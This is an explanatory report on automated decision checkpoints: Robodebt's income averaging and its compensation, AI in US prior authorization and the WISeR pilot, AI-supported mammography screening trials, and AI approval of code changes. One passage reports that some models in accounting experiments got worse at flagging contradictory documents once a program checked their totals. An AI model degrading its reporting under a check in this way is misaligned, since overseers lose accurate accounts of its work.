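Criticism grew quickly once the letters went out in large numbers. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister about the errors caused by averaging. By the end of May 2017 a tribunal that reviews government decisions had rejected averaged debts in about 29 cases. The government did not change the scheme in response, nor did it appeal to a court that could have settled the question. PwC consultants also reviewed the scheme in 2017 and, according to testimony reported by The New Daily (2023), found "a lot of flaws" and clear evidence that it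 would not achieve the expected savings.

Ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it, and that the system had not changed. The second claim had a little truth in it, because Human Services had long compared the same records and had sometimes averaged income. But it had averaged income only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the average was accurate.

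A Social Services lawyer offered a better defence in 2017, advising that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" when someone had been given a chance to provide information but hadn't. A welfare agency does need some way to deal with people who ignore its letters, since otherwise anyone could keep an overpayment by not replying. But the lawyer cited no statute or court decision, and an unanswered letter is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight five years earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, nevertheless concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful.

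The Royal Commission rejected the government's defence and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. It also doubted the savings estimate, because a mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed 20,000 files for each year, which had probably yielded most of the money.

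Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister, testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The Royal Commission rejected this as untrue, in a passage read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The commission also found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared.

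The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. The Ombudsman's review was meant to be an independent check on the scheme, but it depended on what the departments chose to disclose.

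### Refunds and compensation since 2019

The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. That November the government conceded a test case. The court later declared that a debt was invalid if the department had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount each fortnight. Averaging a steady salary could therefore still be acceptable, because other evidence would show that the salary was steady.

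Refunds began in July 2020. In June 2021 Murphy approved a further $112 million, mainly to compensate people for the time the government had held their money. He thought there was little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had lacked, and these supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers.

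In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved up to $548.5 million more, including up to $475 million for compensation. People can take $1,750 without proving any loss if the government collected more from them than they turned out to owe. Those who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they paid, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead.

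AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that payments would go out before the end of 2026, but the projections before the court ran to February 2027 for fixed payments and July 2028 for individual assessments. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill, which exempts the compensation from income tests, as passed in September. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that helped fund the litigation has appealed over its own share.

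SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That almost exactly equals the withdrawn debts plus the two settlements, so it seems to include about $1 billion that the government demanded but never collected. The settlements come to as much as $660.5 million, on top of the refunds and the cost of running the scheme.

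### Whether an agent could have done better

An AI agent with permission to ask for payslips would probably have avoided many of the errors. It could have written to hundreds of thousands of people, read payslips and bank statements in different formats, and asked employers about missing dates. For the woman in the example, one letter from her employer would have been enough. The evidence was often obtainable. About 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the original class action got nothing from the first settlement because their debts were based largely on payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied.

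The harder cases are those in which nobody replies or the payslips no longer exist. An agent instructed to average income whenever it lacked evidence would produce the same unlawful debts as the fixed rule. It would have to be able to stop and report that it could not determine the person's income. Checking that it does so may take careful testing, since some models in Tumpati and colleagues' accounting experiments became worse at reporting contradictory documents once they had a program checking their totals. An agent would also need legal authority to demand records. The Robodebt letters told people that they had to respond, but the department had not issued them under any legal provision that would have required an answer.

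Even if an agent gathered evidence well, the burden of proof would be in the wrong place if people still had to show that they owed nothing. To fix this, the department would have to establish each fortnight's income itself and drop the case if it couldn't. It would then miss some real overpayments, perhaps including the neighbour's. The officers had accepted this too when they pursued only the strongest 20,000 files a year. An agent could extend their method to more files, though the department would probably recover less money from each additional one.

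An agent could reasonably close cases in the recipient's favour, while only an officer could raise a debt. Some rules for health insurers similarly require a person to make any decision to refuse treatment. The manual version of Robodebt suggests that this would help only if the officer had to have evidence for the particular fortnights in question before raising a debt. The agent could attach the evidence for each fortnight to the demand. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so recipients had no practical way to find the mistake.

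The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that departments explain in plain language how the process works. It also recommended that departments make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and suggested a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Publishing the rule would have been easy, and an expert who saw it in 2015 could have found the central flaw with one example of someone who had worked for half the year.

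## Treatment approvals by health insurers

In the United States, a doctor often needs a health insurer's approval before giving a treatment, because the insurer may otherwise refuse to pay. The industry calls this prior authorization, and it is very common in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. The health research organisation KFF counted nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in Medicare Advantage in 2024. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) quotes this figure in a lawsuit against the government.

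The facts for each decision usually come from three sources. The clinic's records show the patient's symptoms and what she has already tried, the insurer's policy lists the conditions for payment, and past claims show whether she has recently had the same treatment. Part of the check is therefore the kind of fact-gathering that Ford automated. But even when two competent doctors have all the facts, they can disagree about whether the patient needs the treatment.

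### From request to decision

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely asked doctors to get approval in advance until January 2026. That month, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, one technology company uses AI and its own clinicians to review requests for a short list of services. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes each step in the review of a request.

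Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. The clinic's staff send a form with the patient's Medicare number and the billing codes, along with supporting records, to the company that reviews these requests. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists visit notes, scans and earlier treatments as examples of supporting records. The company first checks that the patient has traditional Medicare, that the doctor is eligible and that the injection is on the WISeR list. If the Medicare number is missing or wrong, the company dismisses the request without medical review, and the staff have to submit a new one.

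Otherwise, software and clinicians compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. If the request meets them, the company issues an approval that lasts 120 days. If it doesn't appear to meet them, a clinician must review it before the company can refuse. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit as often as she likes and can ask to discuss the case with a clinician who knows the condition. She can also skip the request, give the injection and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

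The clinic also needs a tracking number to get paid. Medicare's claims system produces these numbers in batches, which can take 24 to 36 hours. Another contractor, which processes Medicare claims in the region, has to request the number and pass it to the technology company, which passes it to the clinic.

Many of these steps can cause a delay that has nothing to do with medical judgement. Under California's SB 1120, a 2024 law on how insurers review treatment, an insurer that cannot decide in time must tell the doctor and patient in writing whether it is waiting for documents, an expert reviewer or a further test. The usual limit of five business days starts only once the insurer has the information it reasonably needs, according to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). If a clinic takes three weeks to find an old scan and the insurer then answers in four days, the patient has waited 25 days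 and the insurer has met the limit. Joining the records could remove most of the three weeks, but it would shorten the four days much less if a doctor spends them on a hard case.

Many of WISeR's early delays were clerical. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS told the New Jersey company in a letter that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. In Arizona, doctors had requests approved but could not get paid because the tracking number had not arrived, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. RISE's *New report* adds that Medicare's claims contractors did not accept approval numbers issued by the technology companies. The pilot had created another set of separate records that failed to match, much as Ford's had.

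Hanson cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. A hospital association ran the survey and a senator who opposes the pilot published it, so those hospitals may not be typical.

### Faster exchange of records

A federal rule that CMS (2024) announced in January 2024 requires many insurers to connect their systems with doctors' systems through a common electronic format, generally by January 2027. A clinic's software should then be able to check whether a treatment needs approval, find out which documents the insurer requires, and send them. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, the public programmes for children and people on low incomes, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace.

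Deadlines for decisions took effect a year earlier, in January 2026. All of these insurers except the marketplace plans now have 72 hours to answer urgent requests and seven calendar days to answer others, TechTarget reports. They can extend the seven days to 14, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*, and must give a specific reason for a refusal, such as why the documents were inadequate. In April 2026, CMS proposed limits for drug requests of 24 hours if urgent and 72 hours otherwise, starting in October 2027.

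Becker's Payer Issues' *Insurers' prior authorization commitments, 1 year in* also describes a voluntary pledge made in June 2025 by insurers whose plans cover 257 million people. They aim to give at least 80% of approvals in real time in 2027. But as worded in Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *2026 will bring progress on simplifying prior authorization*, the target covers only electronic requests that arrive with all the clinical documents and that the insurer approves. If half of all requests arrived that way and insurers approved 90% of them, insurers could meet the target by answering only 36% of all requests instantly. RealClearHealth's *Prior Authorization* (2025) cites an industry estimate that only 35% of medical plans had a fully electronic process in 2024.

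By mid-2026, the insurers' trade association, AHIP, reported 11% fewer prior authorizations, a drop of about 6.5 million, according to SmartBrief's *AHIP26* (2026). MedCity News (2026) puts the cut in Medicare Advantage at 15%. Insurers made at least part of these cuts by dropping the requirement for some treatments, so the figures show little about whether joined records speed up the remaining authorizations. KFF Health News reports that AHIP did not explain which treatments no longer need authorization, and that the public dashboards a federal official had suggested were coming do not exist.

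### Who may refuse

Under SB 1120, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and must first consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The refusal sent to the doctor must include the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. The state can inspect the software.

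The law is less clear about approvals. It does not forbid software from approving a request, but it reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which, read literally, could include a decision to approve. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats both provisions without resolving the ambiguity.

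Seven more states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, and RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts more than a dozen states with such rules. The new laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are in force. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah start in January 2027, and Illinois's, which concerns claims rather than advance approvals, starts in 2028. Iowa's law explicitly allows AI to do the first review but not to be the sole basis for a refusal, delay or downgrade. Arizona's earlier law has stricter requirements for human review. According to the American Medical Association, it requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and exercise independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

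State AI laws don't cover every health plan. Federal law usually exempts private employers' self-insured plans, according to *Federal vs. state AI rules* from Becker's Payer Issues. Medicare Advantage follows federal rules, which also require a clinician to review refusals. Some state protections may not last, because an executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it thinks conflict with federal policy (National Health Law Program, *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*).

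Most insurers appear to accept that AI can approve treatment but clinicians must review refusals. NAIC (2026), a presentation of their pledge to state regulators, has the heading "AI Limited to Approvals" and describes clinicians' review of refusals as existing practice. In a national survey cited by the National Health Law Program, roughly three-quarters of plans used AI for approvals, while about 8% to 12% used it to support refusals. In WISeR, CMS likewise wants automatic approvals wherever possible but requires a clinician to review every refusal.

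### The cost of each mistake

The case for this asymmetry is that a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong approval. A wrong approval wastes the price of the treatment, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain or let a disease get worse. If these two costs are L and H, as in the cost rule, and q is the probability that the treatment is unnecessary, refusing is better on average only when

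q·L > (1 − q)·H

or, put differently, when q is greater than H/(H + L). Suppose an injection costs $1,000, and going without it when she needs it costs the patient the equivalent of $9,000. The insurer should then refuse only if it is more than 90% sure that she doesn't need it. An insurer that counted only its own costs would refuse far more often. If a wrong refusal cost it just $100 in phone calls and paperwork, it would save money by refusing whenever q was above about 9%. Robodebt's accounts left out the costs to recipients in much the same way.

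It makes sense to have clinicians review only the requests that software doesn't approve, because a wrongful refusal can do serious harm. But either reviewer can then approve a request, an arrangement Sah and Stiglitz analyzed, so more bad requests get through than if both had to approve. No person sees the ones that the software wrongly approves.

Wrong approvals can hurt patients too. CMS lists pain, bleeding and infection among the possible harms of unnecessary procedures, and notes that some providers have implanted nerve stimulators in patients who may not have benefited. If an unnecessary operation costs $1,000 and does $8,000 worth of harm, and a wrong refusal still costs $9,000, the insurer should refuse once it is more than 50% sure the operation is unnecessary. For treatments like this, it would be reasonable to have a clinician review doubtful approvals as well.

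Approving every request automatically leaves no check. About a month before WISeR began, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. EFF found this in records it obtained through its lawsuit. The plan complied with the rule that only a clinician may refuse a request, but it would not have stopped any waste.

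### WISeR's first results

The first published study suggests that WISeR quickly changed what doctors did. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a comparison of health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports no significant change in untargeted services, so a general fall in medical care probably doesn't explain the drop. The records also included patients without Medicare, whom the pilot did not cover, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

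The study could not establish whether patients needed the care they did not receive. The decline was largest in the first three months, when the companies' systems also had the most problems, so some doctors may have postponed treatments or given up requesting approval. That would reduce useful and useless care alike. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, WISeR has made Medicare a tighter reviewer, but nobody yet knows whether Medicare has become better at telling useful care from useless care.

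Congress may end the WISeR pilot before its results are known. The Senate voted down a repeal in July 2026 (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House committee had approved a bill to bar federal funding for the pilot, but the bill stalled. The stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, and Hanson notes that lawmakers could use the next spending bill to stop the pilot.

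### Whether the clinician is a real check

The clinicians who review WISeR refusals work for companies that earn money from refusals. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company receives a share of what Medicare would on average have spent on the refused service. It loses the payment if the doctor gets the refusal overturned. CMS also reduces payments to companies whose decisions are inaccurate or late, but only by 5% to 10%, according to EFF's records.

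Suppose a company earns $100 per refusal and correctly refuses 1,000 requests, for $100,000. If it also wrongly refuses 200 requests and nobody challenges them, it earns $120,000, or $108,000 after a 10% reduction. If doctors get half of the 200 overturned, it earns $99,000 after the same reduction. In this example, wrong refusals stay profitable until doctors overturn nearly half of them, ignoring the cost of handling resubmissions. CMS can also impose stronger sanctions, by withholding payment altogether or removing a company from the pilot. But paying the same for a review whatever its outcome would be a more direct solution.

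The companies' results differ widely. In the first three months, Virtix, the company for Washington, refused more requests than it approved, according to EFF. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a news report that the company in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review. If both figures cover the same requests, the physician's review reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or 58%. Some of those reversals may have come from new documents, but the rate is high enough to show that the review is a substantive check.

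ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, using a system in which software flagged claims and doctors signed off on them in batches. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. No one can read a medical file in that time, so they can have added little to the software's decisions. Cigna replied that these were reviews of bills after treatment, so no patient went without care. Patients could still end up with the bill, however. KFF Health News notes that other outlets have also reported rapid refusals by algorithm with little apparent review.

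Requiring a doctor to make the refusal would not by itself have prevented this, because doctors did sign the refusals. SB 1120 also requires the clinician to consider the patient's own history, but a regulator needs evidence that the clinician did so. Reviewers who see long runs of similar cases tend to stop reading them. An insurer could detect this by logging how long each file was open and how often the clinician disagreed with the software. A disagreement rate near zero means either that the software is excellent or that clinicians are not checking it.

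### What appeals can measure

In November 2023 the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the insurer used it to override doctors and that it had an error rate of more than 90%, based on how often refusals were reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth denied that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed.

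Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it covers only the refusals that patients appealed. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) quotes SB 1120's author, who cited KFF data showing that patients appealed less than 0.2% of more than 49 million refused claims in 2021. If patients appeal two refusals in every 1,000 and win both, the reversal rate is 100%, but we still know almost nothing about the other 998 refusals.

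Appeals are more common for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage. KFF found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023, and that insurers at least partly reversed about 82% of those appealed, or about 98 of every 1,000 refusals overall. The share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. Even the 10% assumes that each reversal corrected a mistake, but some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time.

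The true share is probably well below 82%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. DLA Piper (2026) points out that under WISeR, an appeal is possible only after the doctor has given the treatment and submitted a claim. A patient who goes without treatment because she can't risk the bill won't appear in the appeal statistics, even if her case was strong.

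Appeals also can't be used to measure wrong approvals, because patients who get the treatment have no reason to appeal. To estimate how often approvals and refusals are wrong, an insurer could have independent clinicians judge a random sample of both without knowing the original decisions. CMS already audits the WISeR companies' decisions against its coverage rules. Publishing separate error rates for approvals and refusals would help resolve the argument over WISeR more than counting appeals would.

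## The second reader in breast-cancer screening

In most European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists examine every mammogram because one alone misses too many cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one more cancer for roughly every 2,300 second readings, which take a radiologist about 45 hours at 50 an hour.

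Both radiologists look at the same images, and the second may notice a shadow that the first overlooked. The second reading is meant to catch errors, so no shared database would make it unnecessary. If a reader is unsure, two radiologists usually discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

Finding enough readers is difficult. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and forecasts put the shortfall at 40% by 2028. Yet the great majority of the images radiologists read twice show no cancer.

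### How the MASAI trial sorted mammograms

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether screening could drop the second reader for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by AI. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

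In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lång and colleagues published the results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 (76%) | One | 6 | About 5,100 |
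| 8–9 | 6,351 (16%) | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 (7%) | Two | 208 | 14 |

The software failed to score another 306 examinations, which went through ordinary double reading.

A radiologist still read every examination, so the trial did not test AI working alone. The radiologists saw the risk score for each one. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unaided and then saw the software's marks on suspicious areas. The researchers turned the marks off for lower scores because they might distract radiologists or cause false alarms.

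Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected a low score to make readers less likely to recall a healthy woman, and a high score to make them look harder. They told readers to recall anyone in the riskiest 1% unless the software was obviously wrong. Readers recalled only 189 of the 490 women flagged this way, so they were not just following the software. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. Radiologists made every decision to recall, so a doctor was answerable for each one.

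### More cancers found with fewer readings

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, or 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women. Radiologists recalled nearly the same number of women without cancer in each group, 772 with AI and 765 without, or about 1.5% of each group. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the other group's 109,692.

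A higher detection rate doesn't show how many dangerous cancers screening missed. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. This concern applies especially to in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The AI group had 68 of these and the other group had 45. About half of the increase was in high-grade cases and none was in the lowest grade, which is somewhat reassuring.

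Earlier screening technologies also give reason for caution. Lång and colleagues write that an older generation of detection software increased false alarms and never justified its cost. In one evaluation, its use was associated with a 34% rise in diagnoses of in situ cancer but no rise in diagnoses of invasive cancer. Tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, finds more cancers than standard mammography, but researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces the number that appear between screenings.

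### Cancers that appear between screenings

Those later cases, called interval cancers, are the better test of a reader. They are cancers diagnosed after a woman has had a clear result, either before her next screening or within two years. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Interval cancers were MASAI's main outcome, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report them in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

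The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, or about 82 and 93 women. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the work that AI would save. The AI-supported method passed narrowly, because the upper end of the confidence interval was 18%. This result makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely, but it does not establish that AI reduced them, or even that the two methods are equally good.

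The size of the margin is a value judgement. A 20% increase in interval cancers would mean about 35 more per 100,000 women screened. Someone who thinks a programme can easily hire more radiologists should want a smaller margin than someone who expects women to wait months for a reading.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The difference was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it would have appeared without any drop in interval cancers, because screening with AI detected more cancers. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers but had as many interval cancers as the group without AI (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

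Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. Yet screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, and only about 11 fewer were found in that group afterwards. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest should be cancers that would have been found later, where earlier detection may help, and cancers that would never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to show how many there were of each, because finding the first kind early should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group in those rounds.

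Even interval cancers are an imperfect measure of readers' mistakes. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes radiologists' review of the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. The radiologists judged that the original readers had clearly missed 17% of the cancers and that others had left only faint signs. The remaining 41% had not been visible at all, so no reader, human or software, could have caught every cancer.

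### Why a trial was possible

Few checkpoints in office work could be tested this way. Sweden invites women for screening every 18 months to two years, and a regional registry records cancers no matter which doctor finds them. Researchers can therefore usually find a mistake within about two years. By contrast, an insurer that refuses a treatment often never learns whether the patient needed it.

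A comparison group was also easy to create. The hospital's image system randomly assigned each examination to a group after the X-ray, and only 0.2% of the first 80,000 women opted out. Without a comparison group, a rate of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 would have meant little, because the rate also depends on the women's ages and how often they attend screening.

The trial still had to be very large, because when fewer than two women in 1,000 have the outcome, it takes about 100,000 participants to have a good chance of ruling out a 20% increase. The answer would take years, so the researchers also planned an early safety check on the first 80,000 women. The check used the detection rate, which is a poor final measure but a reasonable way to spot a sudden failure. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's rate had been as low as 3 per 1,000, but it was 6.1.

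### Images that no radiologist reads

The MASAI figures give some reason to drop the remaining reader for low-risk images. Radiologists read 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and found six cancers, or one for about every 100 hours of reading. In ordinary double reading, a second reader finds an extra cancer for every 45 hours. Without the low-risk readings, the AI group's workload would have been about 81% below that of the other group, instead of 44%. Under the cost rule, whether the six cancers justify the time depends on how much harm a delayed diagnosis would have done.

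A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested something close to this on 31,301 women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the software alone cleared low-risk examinations, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. Workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. For each additional cancer found, about six more women without cancer came back for tests. As in MASAI, these figures do not show how many cancers appeared later among the women the software cleared.

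Norwegian researchers reached a similar estimate from 30,724 past examinations. According to the commentary *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), sending radiologists only the high-risk images could cut their reading by about 70% but miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In MASAI, the six cancers in low-risk examinations were 2.5% of the total.

Readers also recall women for symptoms the women have reported, such as a lump. These accounted for about a quarter of recalls among the MASAI women whose examinations had a single reader. Software that analyses only the X-ray would clear some of these women, so a programme that dropped the reader would need to send anyone who reported a symptom to a radiologist, whatever score the software gave her.

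### Over-reliance and loss of skill

A single reader who trusts the software too much provides little check on it. In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

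In MASAI, the unchanged false-alarm rate suggests that readers weren't accepting every mark, and the interval cancers give no sign that low AI scores made them careless. But 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and the trial allowed only those with more than two years to read alone. Lång and colleagues warn that readers may come to rely on AI more once studies have shown it is safe.

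The trial may also have accidentally protected the radiologists' skills. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so everyone kept practising without AI about half the time. A hospital that adopted the system for all women would need to schedule sessions without AI to preserve this practice. It would also have to decide how new radiologists should get their first two years of experience.

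Direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit from AI. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths called adenomas. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so differences between patients or busier schedules could explain some of the fall. But the doctors were already experienced, and the drop came within months.

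Radiologists can also trust the software too little. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with Google's AI in the records of 45,602 British women, and had 22 specialists, working in pairs, settle the cases that needed a further decision. The pairs overruled 93 correct warnings. In 80 of these cases, the original screening had also missed the cancer, and doctors found it only later. Many of the warnings were hard to believe, since the software had failed to mark the cancer in 36 of the 84 women for whom researchers knew its location.

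The AI arrangement wrongly flagged 11.8% of women without cancer, which the specialists reduced to 3.2%. Overall, the arrangement was non-inferior to two human readers, but case discussions rose by 53%, which reduced the saving in reading time to an estimated 40%.

An alternative is to keep both readers and use AI to check for cancers they missed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* describes a Scottish trial of this approach. The original readers could not see the AI's results, so the results could not influence them. Senior readers then re-examined images that the original readers had cleared but the AI had flagged. This found 11 more cancers among 10,889 women, but it adds to radiologists' work.

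### Other countries and other machines

Results from other countries are mostly similar to Sweden's. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were about the same. This study did not assign women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

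*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combines 26 studies published up to the end of 2025. It concludes that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader or to sort images, but not to replace the radiologist. Because the software's accuracy varied so much between studies, the paper advises each screening programme to test it on its own images before using it.

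In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set the recall threshold for Google's software using images from 2016, then tested the software at two London screening services in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks, which lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%. In older records, the software recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine, compared with 6.3% of those X-rayed on the older one.

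The London services could spot this problem quickly because it caused too many recalls. If a new machine had made the software miss more cancers instead, the recall rate might have looked normal or even improved, and the interval cancers would have taken years to accumulate.

Britain is now running a much larger trial of replacing the second reader with AI. The trial, called EDITH, involves 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. British women are screened every three years, so a full count of interval cancers will take longer than in Sweden.

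By the time a trial reports its interval-cancer results, the software will have changed. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and its interval-cancer results appeared more than four years after the first woman joined. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of an AI model on Norwegian images. Version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. The MASAI researchers planned to store the trial's mammograms so they could test later versions on images with known outcomes. Those tests would quickly show whether an update scores the images differently, but not how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

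## Software changes merged without a human reviewer

Software companies have gone further than most in letting AI approve work, partly because programmers often learn within minutes that a change has broken something. By comparison, a breast-screening programme may wait two years to learn that a reader missed a cancer.

A programmer who wants to change shared code normally opens a pull request showing every line she would add or delete. Automated tests run, a colleague reads the change and asks for corrections or approves it, and someone merges it. Meta (2022), which calls a proposed change a diff, wrote that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception", but four years later it was letting software approve many of them.

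### What a human reviewer contributes

Finding bugs is a smaller part of code review than one might expect. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) classified review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When people reviewed other people's code, about half of their opening comments suggested ways to make it clearer or easier to maintain. Another 31% were questions, such as why the author was removing something. Of the 25,673 specific edits that human reviewers proposed, only 616 concerned defects.

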